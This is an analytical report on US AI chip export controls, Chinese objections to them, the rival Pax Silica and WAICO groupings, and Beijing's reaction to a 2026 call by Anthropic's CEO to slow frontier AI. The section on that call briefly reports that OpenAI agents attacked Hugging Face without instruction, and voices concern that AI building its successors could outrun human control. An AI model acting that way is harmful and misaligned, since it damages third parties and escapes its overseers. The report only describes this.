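The reversals on Nvidia's chips are harder for Washington to explain. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and in July it changed its mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that month that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The later decision to allow the much stronger H200 came with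 a 25% tariff, though neither payment makes the chips safer to sell.

Still, in both cases the commercial motive led Washington to sell more. The companies that would gain if the controls were a commercial plot have spent years arguing against them, and Combs (2025), in *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*, reports that both Nvidia and Microsoft consider the controls self-defeating. The record supports Beijing's claims that Washington wants to keep its lead and that commercial considerations enter the licensing decisions, but not the stronger charge that security is a pretext.

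### Has the yard grown?

| Date | Change | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Lower performance thresholds; more products and countries | Wider |
| April 2024 | Revisions and clarifications of the 2023 rules | Little change |
| December 2024 | Further limits on China's ability to make advanced chips | Wider |
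| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips, and of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models | Much wider, but withdrawn before it took effect |
| April to August 2025 | H20 sales to China stopped, then allowed | Wider, then narrower |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Narrower |
| June 2026 | Foreign nationals barred from two Anthropic models | Wider, partly reversed within weeks |
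| November 2026 | Rented computing power; licences for five more countries | Wider |

US export controls have clearly tended to expand. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported in 2023 that people expected updates at least once a year, which proved about right. Some changes were minor, and BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* mostly tidied up the previous October's rules. But CNAS, whose staff include supporters of export controls, also said the controls expanded significantly in scale and scope during the Biden years.

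Washington's best answer is that it has raised the fence more than it has widened the yard. The November 2026 rule covers the same class of chips as before and blocks another route to them, remote access. In the rule, BIS calls it a "logical extension of existing controls", according to TechCrunch as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule had already banned renting out the chips remotely, as National Law Review notes with some sarcasm. This is hard to believe, since BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale, apparently because it thought it needed one.

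Even on Washington's terms, the "small yard" of restricted technology has grown. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that imported its chips lawfully may need American permission if it later rents too much of their capacity to Chinese customers. The rules used to cover the sale of a chip, and now they also cover what its foreign owner does with it years later. That the yard is growing is the best supported of the five Chinese claims, with the one qualification that Washington has twice allowed exports of chips it had been refusing.

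### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced models. It was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse American AI. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the administration lifted the controls on Fable, the version for the general public, after new safeguards were in place. In early July only some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos.

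This episode helps the Chinese argument more than any other. Earlier controls mostly concerned hardware, which a customer keeps once it arrives, but customers can lose access overnight to a model that runs on its maker's computers. A German bank or a Kenyan hospital that had built a service on Fable would have lost it without warning, because of a danger that had nothing to do with either. The episode gives users a strong reason to prefer models they can download and keep.

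The order is weaker evidence of a plan to hold other countries back. It covered all foreigners, treating British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones, so it does not fit the charge of an exclusive bloc. Anthropic shut down access worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign, and Washington had relented on the general-purpose model by early July. The order looks more like a hurried reaction to a dangerous product. A hasty order from a supplier's government may still be as bad for foreign customers as a malicious one.

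### Supply chains and trade rules

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is the easiest part of this complaint to confirm, because the November 2026 rule requires foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Beijing objects to the principle, while Washington maintains that it may attach conditions to American technology anywhere in the world.

The disruption so far is modest. Some data centres will lose their main customers, but the chip trade as a whole is far from breaking down. Hindustan Times reports that bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to provide computing power to ByteDance. Operators who already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)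 from VOA, the American state broadcaster.

Whether the controls break trade law is unsettled. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the chip controls in December 2022. The WTO's main agreement on goods generally forbids members to restrict exports, which supports China's case, but Article XXI of the agreement allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. Washington argues that each government judges this for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that panels may check whether the circumstances exist. The United States rejects that reading, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since the end of 2019. Chinese officials can fairly say that the controls may break the rules, but they usually state it as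 a fact.

### Developing countries

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it hard to maintain Sullivan's 2023 claim that the controls were "not targeting emerging economies". According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule let buyers in eighteen allied countries and territories import advanced chips freely. Nearly all of these were rich, and none was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Most other countries would have had a national cap. American and allied cloud companies with a general authorization would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips inside the United States and partner countries.

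The rule was less harsh on small buyers than this suggests. It exempted up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance per recipient per year, about 1,700 H100s, which is more than most companies in poor countries could afford. The rule also offended many rich countries. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the European Commission's complaint that it downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on American AI. Such complaints led the Trump administration to drop the rule.

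The November 2026 rule gives Beijing a smaller but sounder example. BIS justifies the new licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries by citing a high risk that the chips will end up in China. According to The Vanguard USA, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian company building a data centre at home therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in Brazil may not need. There is a security argument for the exemption, since Washington can punish an American company more easily, but it is also discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word.

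Outside those five countries, the Chinese claim is overstated. In most of the developing world, money, electricity and engineers are probably scarcer than export licences. Beijing has a stronger case when it says Washington treats developing countries' access to AI as something it may adjust for its own purposes.

### Do the controls work?

In December 2024 BIS announced that its export controls had "hindered" China's ability to produce advanced chips and AI, though it was judging its own work. Global Times says the controls don't work, and cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model performed well in early 2025 at a low computing cost. But R1 is weak evidence for that claim, because DeepSeek says it trained the underlying model on Nvidia H800s, which American rules had allowed into China until October 2023. R1 showed that good engineers could do a great deal with mid-range American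 chips, but not that they could do without them.

Estimates of chip supply mostly favour the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of BIS, said in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. About three times as many H200s, some 600,000, were later in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Kessler had a reason to keep his estimate low, and the investment bank Jefferies was more optimistic about China at the time. According to Combs, Jefferies expected SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, to reach an advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers (silicon discs that are each cut into many chips) a month in 2025. More recent reporting in Hindustan Times still puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips.

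Chinese developers have partly compensated for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei links hundreds of thousands of its chips together and says that the result approaches leading American systems. China has plenty of electricity to run so many chips. *Doing Their Own Work Well*, a November 2025 newsletter from the consultancy Trivium, cites reports that local governments were cutting some large data centres' energy bills by up to half to offset the cost of less efficient domestic chips. Subsidies on that scale suggest that the controls had imposed a real cost that Beijing could afford to pay.

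The clearest signs of delay come from late 2026. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told Reuters. One of them thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027. Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the new rule could delay the release into 2027. These accounts, reported in The Business Times, are anonymous, and a company that wants sympathy from Beijing or patience from investors might exaggerate.

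The new rule cannot have caused all of this, because it took effect on 19 November, when GLM-5.5 was already late. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed better American defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of development. A developer first gives a model its basic abilities in a very large training run that needs many chips, so blocking overseas chips delays the next generation of models. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks, where a stronger model's answers are most useful, so blocking distillation delays the next update.

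The controls have done much less to slow the use of AI. The founder of an education technology company told AFP that the effect on firms like his was minimal because few of them train their own models (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). Chinese models are also popular abroad. Global Times cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that give Chinese open-source models 41% of downloads worldwide and American ones 36.5%. Downloads measure popularity more than capability, but they suggest that the controls have not shut Chinese AI out of the rest of the world.

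The Chinese claim about substitution is about half right. Global Times says that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, and cites a JPMorgan forecast that domestic chips could meet about 80% of China's AI infrastructure needs by 2028. American controls surely helped, since a company that may lose its supplier has good reason to look for another. But Beijing is also pushing companies to switch. In late 2025 it ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips, and told those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. Huawei's market share is partly due to both governments keeping Nvidia out, so it is poor evidence that customers prefer Huawei or that American controls alone drove them to it.

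### Claims that conflict with each other

Chinese officials often claim both that the controls do serious harm and that China is advancing regardless. In its October 2026 statement, the commerce ministry complained of severe harm to Chinese companies and also credited their rapid development to long investment in research. The two claims are compatible only in a weaker form, because controls that cripple Chinese AI cannot also be failing. In the weaker form, the controls make frontier training slower and more expensive now, but encourage a domestic chip industry that may make the controls useless later. Few official statements make this argument, perhaps because it admits a current weakness.

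The public mood in China is less confident than the coverage in Global Times. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the chip rule and the action against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. His online post about the darkest hour of Chinese AI models circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down.

Two other pairs of claims conflict less obviously. The charge that the controls are a pretext for protecting American commerce is weaker if they are handing the Chinese market to Huawei. And if developers everywhere are downloading Chinese models, as the state press proudly reports, American controls have not deprived developing countries of AI altogether, though they may have made it harder for those countries to build their own.

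Washington has the reverse difficulty. It says that its controls have hindered China, but also that China is catching up fast enough to justify more of them. Smuggling, rented computing power and distillation would explain how both claims could be true.

The argument over substitution may be easier to settle by the end of 2027. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If V5 comes close to the best American models after training mostly on Huawei hardware, the claim that the controls fail will be much stronger than it was in 2026.

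## Do other governments accept the charge of exclusive blocs?

Few governments repeat Beijing's charge that the United States is building exclusive blocs in AI, and the most outspoken is Iran, which is under heavy American sanctions. Many more have joined WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China founded in July 2026, but they mostly cite technology, training and trade as their reasons. Beijing probably has wider sympathy for its narrower point that nobody should make countries choose between the two camps. In August 2026 American officials drafted a letter that would make countries choose.

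### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI, chip and mineral supply chains, began on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed a declaration that day with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Other accounts list more founders. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and includes Taiwan, Canada and the European Union among the guests.

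Pax Silica's nonbinding founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces, promotes "trusted technology" and the prosperity of "America and its allies and partners". Members can invest together in AI projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

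Pax Silica is therefore exclusive towards China, but much less so towards other countries. India was not in the first group but signed in February 2026, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Ten more countries joined in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The members now include Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, so membership is not limited to rich countries.

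Membership also doesn't guarantee easy access to American chips. Singapore was a founder, yet the November 2026 rule put it under the same new licence requirement as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had all joined WAICO. BIS seems to have looked at where chips were being diverted to China and paid little attention to which group each country had joined.

American officials respond with a charge of their own. When India joined Pax Silica, Helberg said that the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). He presumably meant China's hold on critical minerals, which Beijing had used against the United States during their tariff war. By this account, Pax Silica protects its members from coercion, and China is outside it because China is the most likely source of that coercion.

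A larger and looser group formed in June 2026, when 35 governments signed an American statement on "AI opportunity". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg called the statement a shared commitment on AI for the years ahead. The signatories agreed to cooperate on research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, and to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

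So far Pax Silica has produced more declarations than projects. On 15 November 2026 ten members, including India, Qatar and Singapore, signed another declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), published by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the State Department intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. The site could not establish how much of this had been received or spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system that would use AI to check cargo and speed up approved shipments, starting in Panama. If it works, companies without approval might wait longer at customs, which would be a more practical form of exclusion than anything in the declarations. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had started building the system.

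### The draft letter of August 2026

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft's line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that countries could not have it both ways. According to the Greek trade magazine InfoCom, the official reasoned that a country can hardly present itself as a trusted partner while it belongs to a body that China designed to promote a competing vision of AI.

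The wording leaves governments at least two ways to avoid the ban. All 35 would receive the letter, but the ban is on combining other memberships with the Pax Silica Declaration, which only about 25 have signed. The ban also covers only initiatives whose expectations "conflict" with American ones, and a government could reply that Chinese training courses do not conflict with an American plan for mineral supplies.

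The draft had no date, and the State Department would not comment on it. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported on 19 August that Washington had still not sent it. It is unclear whether a later version went out, or with what changes. The draft is good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but not of American policy.

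On 19 August the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that all countries had the right to decide on their own partners, and that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI", as quoted by Sajid (2026) of the Turkish agency Anadolu. The complaint in the 2023 Initiative was about groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Lin instead defended freedom of choice, which even governments that have never had trouble buying chips can support.

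On 16 November another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, returned to the older complaint, urging countries to avoid exclusive groups and ideological barriers in AI. Her wording was close to the Initiative's. She spoke the day after the San Francisco signing, though UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* does not connect the two.

Unofficial comment in Global Times was harsher. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two.

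### WAICO

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after Li Qiang proposed it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI, according to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz.

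At the opening of the World AI Conference the next day, Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South and predicted that it would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised that China would keep AI safe and controllable through laws, standards and ethical guidelines, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In the same speech, he criticized overstretched national security and solo performances.

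The Chinese government's summary of the agreement's aims includes none of that criticism. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists only benefits, safety, fairness and orderly development. A government could sign without accepting anything Beijing says about the United States, so the number of signatures is very weak evidence of support for the charge.

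Eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The reported total had reached 38 by mid-August, and on 9 November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still gave 38 as the number of founding members. Either other countries had lost interest, or those that join later will not count as founders.

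Even the figure of 38 overstates WAICO's progress, because a state that signs a treaty usually has to approve it at home before being bound by it. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet.

The table lists members of WAICO and Pax Silica. The first 29 WAICO names come from 360.ru, a Russian news site, and the next eight come from a Fudan University report. The Pax Silica names come from The National's June 2026 list. The table is missing one WAICO member and about four Pax Silica members.

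| Region | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | China | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| South-East Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore |
| South Asia | Pakistan | India |
| Former Soviet Union | Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Kazakhstan |
| Middle East | Iran, Oman | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
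| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | None |
| Rest of Europe | Serbia | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Costa Rica, United States |

About a fifth of UN members belong to WAICO, a modest share for what Xinhua's headline calls a global organization. Even counting every EU state as part of Pax Silica, more than 100 countries have joined neither group. Most of the world, then, has not yet divided into blocs, though it still might.

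### Is WAICO open in the way Beijing asks of others?

WAICO looks more open to new members than Pax Silica. Before the founding, China said it welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In October China invited the EU, and the European Commission briefed national experts on the offer, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, which cites a Brussels news service. If the EU accepted, it would be in both groupings, which the American draft was meant to prevent. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States in November.

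The members also have little in common politically. Brazil and South Africa are democracies, Oman is a monarchy and Laos is a one-party state. Beijing has not publicly objected to Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica, and the draft American letter has no known Chinese counterpart.

Beijing risks very little with these invitations, though. Washington was never likely to join, and its refusal would support the Chinese claim that America is the one dividing the world. Open membership is also easier to offer because WAICO requires so little of its members. They have so far agreed only to cooperate, whereas Pax Silica's members may have to align their export controls.

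Equal treatment inside the organization is harder to judge, because the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement does not describe how WAICO admits new members, how they vote or who pays. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, the voting rules let China block major decisions alone, because those decisions need three-quarters of the votes and China has just over a quarter. If WAICO works the same way, its members will be less equal than the language of joint contribution suggests.

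China already has several advantages in WAICO. It proposed and hosts the organization, and the Russian business site Klerk reports that it is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. When Russia joined, its foreign ministry promised to work on WAICO's procedures so that they reflect the interests of all members, and said that the organization should treat the UN as the central forum on AI, as Rambler reports from the agency TASS. This could be routine diplomatic language, but it may also reflect a junior partner's concern about China's advantages.

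WAICO's position outside the UN system is awkward for Beijing, because China's own Action Plan calls the UN the main channel for AI governance. WAICO can coexist with the UN, as many specialized organizations do, but a country that only wanted a say in AI governance already had a UN forum for that. General Assembly Resolution 79/325, from August 2025, set up a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every member state, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

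On the evening of the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that China had promoted WAICO together with "like-minded countries" (志同道合国家), according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Western governments describe their own groupings in the same way, and Beijing tends to dislike the phrase when others use it. This was a single remark, and the invitations to Brussels and Washington matter more, but it suggests that Chinese diplomats also distinguish friendly countries from others.

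The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 (the group of large rich democracies) and no EU state signed, and that Western observers tend to dismiss WAICO as a show. Four G7 members, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, did join the infrastructure bank as founding members in 2015, although Washington had lobbied its allies to stay out. The bank had money to lend and contracts to award, and relations with China were much better then. WAICO offers less, and Western governments now distrust Beijing on AI.

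India's absence from the Chinese AI grouping may be more damaging, because Beijing says it speaks up for the Global South. India is the second-largest shareholder in the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it does not avoid such bodies on principle, but in AI it has chosen the American grouping.

### Agreement, or interest in what is on offer?

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groupings, and it gave much the same reasons each time. Its government expected Pax Silica to bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India. From WAICO it wanted access to good practice, more AI capacity and a narrower technology gap, according to Zakon.kz. President Tokayev praised China's leadership at the launch and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Neither he nor his government, in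 its published reasons, mentioned American obstruction.

Kazakhstan cannot be counted as a supporter of the charge, but it does not accept the American position either. By joining both, it acted on the view that Lin Jian defended in August. It can do so because it has minerals that chipmakers need and Washington wants. A country with less to sell might find it harder to ignore a letter from the State Department.

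Iran is the clearest case of agreement. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November 2026, the Iranian diplomat Mohammad Reza Ghaebi warned that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" could widen the gaps between countries. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that he also demanded fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models. His language matches that of the Initiative's fourth proposal. But Iran was complaining about sanctions in these terms long before anyone restricted AI chips, so its support is little evidence of how persuasive the Chinese case is. Ghaebi also called for action against military AI, which the agreement apparently does not cover.

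Russia, also under American export controls, was more businesslike. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko mentioned Moscow's wish for transparent rules on "extraterritorial technologies", which slightly resembles the Chinese charge. He also hoped membership would help sell Russian products abroad, according to the Russian agency Interfax.

Xinhua highlighted the presence of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who attended the signing and spoke the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative and said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The first remark helped Beijing, but the second applies to China too, since any handful of leading AI countries would include it. Guterres had made a similar complaint about concentrated power at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, before WAICO existed. He wants every country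 to have a say, which does not commit him to Beijing's explanation of why some countries lack one.

UN resolutions are no better a measure of whether governments accept the charge, because a country can co-sponsor a draft to show support without taking on any obligation. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Both passed without a vote.

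The Chinese resolution of 2024 called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Chinese diplomats could easily cite that against chip controls, yet the United States co-sponsored the resolution and kept its controls. Co-sponsorship by other governments therefore doesn't show that they accept the charge. The difference of about 20 co-sponsors more likely reflects the subject, because developing countries have an obvious interest in a resolution about helping them.

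Large developing countries share part of the complaint. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that the Global South was short of computing power, talent, data and money for AI, and that governance should include access for all. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said at that year's BRICS summit, a meeting of large emerging economies, that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of billionaires. Both men described the same inequality as Chinese officials do, but neither blamed American export controls for it. Lula's remark about billionaires suggests that some governments worry more about American companies than about American export licences.

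Brazil later helped to found WAICO, while India joined Pax Silica, although the Biden administration's abandoned plan for worldwide chip licensing had left India out of the favoured group. That exclusion should have made India receptive to the Chinese argument, but India did not join the Chinese organization. Its long border dispute with China and its own reasons to fear dependence on Chinese minerals evidently mattered more.

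African governments are the largest group in WAICO, with at least 13 members. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, dozens of African governments endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI. They have asked most consistently for money, data, skills and computing power, and China offers some help with these. Nigeria and Egypt, two of the continent's biggest economies, were not among WAICO's first 29 signatories or the eight that followed in July.

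The 5,000 training places that Xi promised are unlikely to have persuaded anyone by themselves. That is 1,000 a year, or about 27 a year for each of China's partners in WAICO if nobody else got any. Access to Chinese models cannot be the whole explanation either, because the popular ones are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. A Kenyan company, for example, can use them without a treaty. ChinaTechNews cites Hugging Face figures of more than three billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. Governments may be hoping for data centres and investment later, or for good relations with a major trading partner.

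In South-East Asia, at least seven governments have joined WAICO, and Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica. The members of the two groups do not behave like opposing camps. Malaysia, a founder of WAICO, has required permits since July 2025 to re-export American AI chips, which helps Washington enforce the controls that Beijing condemns. Singapore's leaders have said for years that they do not want to choose between the United States and China.

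Most of these governments want American chips, Chinese trade and help from both countries. As long as they can have all three, they have no reason to accept either side's account of the other. If the United States demanded that they leave WAICO, governments that now treat exclusive blocs as China's quarrel would have to give something up, and they would experience for themselves what Beijing is complaining about.

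## How did Beijing respond when American AI leaders called for a slowdown?

In September 2026 the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for slower development of frontier AI, and Beijing responded with much the same argument it uses against chip controls. Chinese officials and state media objected mainly to the measures against China that came with the proposal. The foreign ministry took questions about the proposal on two consecutive days and never said whether China would accept a slowdown. Some outlets attributed harsh remarks to the Chinese government, but the harshest of these came from a newspaper or were about a different American move.

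### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had also attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to.

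Amodei did not propose a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take longer to make them safe, and he hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements raise legal problems.
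3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also argued that the United States could slow down by no more than its lead over China, according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a Korean account of that month's events. If it slowed further, he said, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would get ahead.

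Amodei therefore wanted to protect America's lead. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). According to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres and distillation, as well as better protection for the parameters of American models. He expected these measures, if done well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

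A rough estimate shows why Amodei combined the slowdown with the controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. It puts the gap at 13 or 14 months if they could not follow American work closely, for example by distilling American models or reusing methods that American companies had already proved. If China kept up its own pace, the United States could lose about half a year and stay ahead, or about twice that if it stopped China from following. Amodei's measures would not fully prevent that, so the gain would be smaller, but part of the extra time for safety work in America would still come from delaying China.

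The plan also divides countries by political system, a division the 2023 Initiative opposes. Companies in democracies would agree on limits among themselves, while authoritarian governments would be partners only "to the extent this is possible". Amodei would presumably say that the division reflects whom Washington can trust. Chinese critics did not have to infer that he wanted to stay ahead, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

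OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. OhmyNews points out that Altman and Musk publicly backed pacing but did not say they backed the measures against China. Most Chinese commentators ignored this distinction.

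The order of events matters, because some later reports confused one Chinese statement with another.

| September 2026 | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Three security agencies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation | |
| 9 | | Commerce ministry rejects the accusation |
| 12 | Amodei publishes his essay | |
| 13 | Amodei tells CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" is what happens if China does not slow down | Global Times editorial; state security minister's article on AI risks appears online |
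| 14 | President Trump calls the slowdown campaign a "SICK conspiracy" | Foreign ministry's first answer; China Daily editorial |
| 15 | Speaker of the House rejects a moratorium | Foreign ministry's second answer |
| 16 | | Global Times report treats both American camps as one |

### The foreign ministry's two answers

On 14 September, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question from a Reuters reporter that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". This translation appears in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report published by KPBS.

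Guo's Chinese words, 散播各种威胁叙事, mean "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The threat could just as well be China as AI, since the reporter had mentioned both the slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The English word "fearmongering" suggests that Guo was dismissing people who are afraid of AI.

Two Chinese state outlets reported the exchange differently. Xinhua's report of the Foreign Ministry's answer put "AI threat narratives" in its headline, opened with Guo's statement, and then gave the reporter's question, including the executives' call to slow down. State television's summary said the question was about American companies that call China's AI a threat, and left out the slowdown. Viewers of that version would have thought Guo was defending China against an insult rather than answering a question about how fast to build AI.

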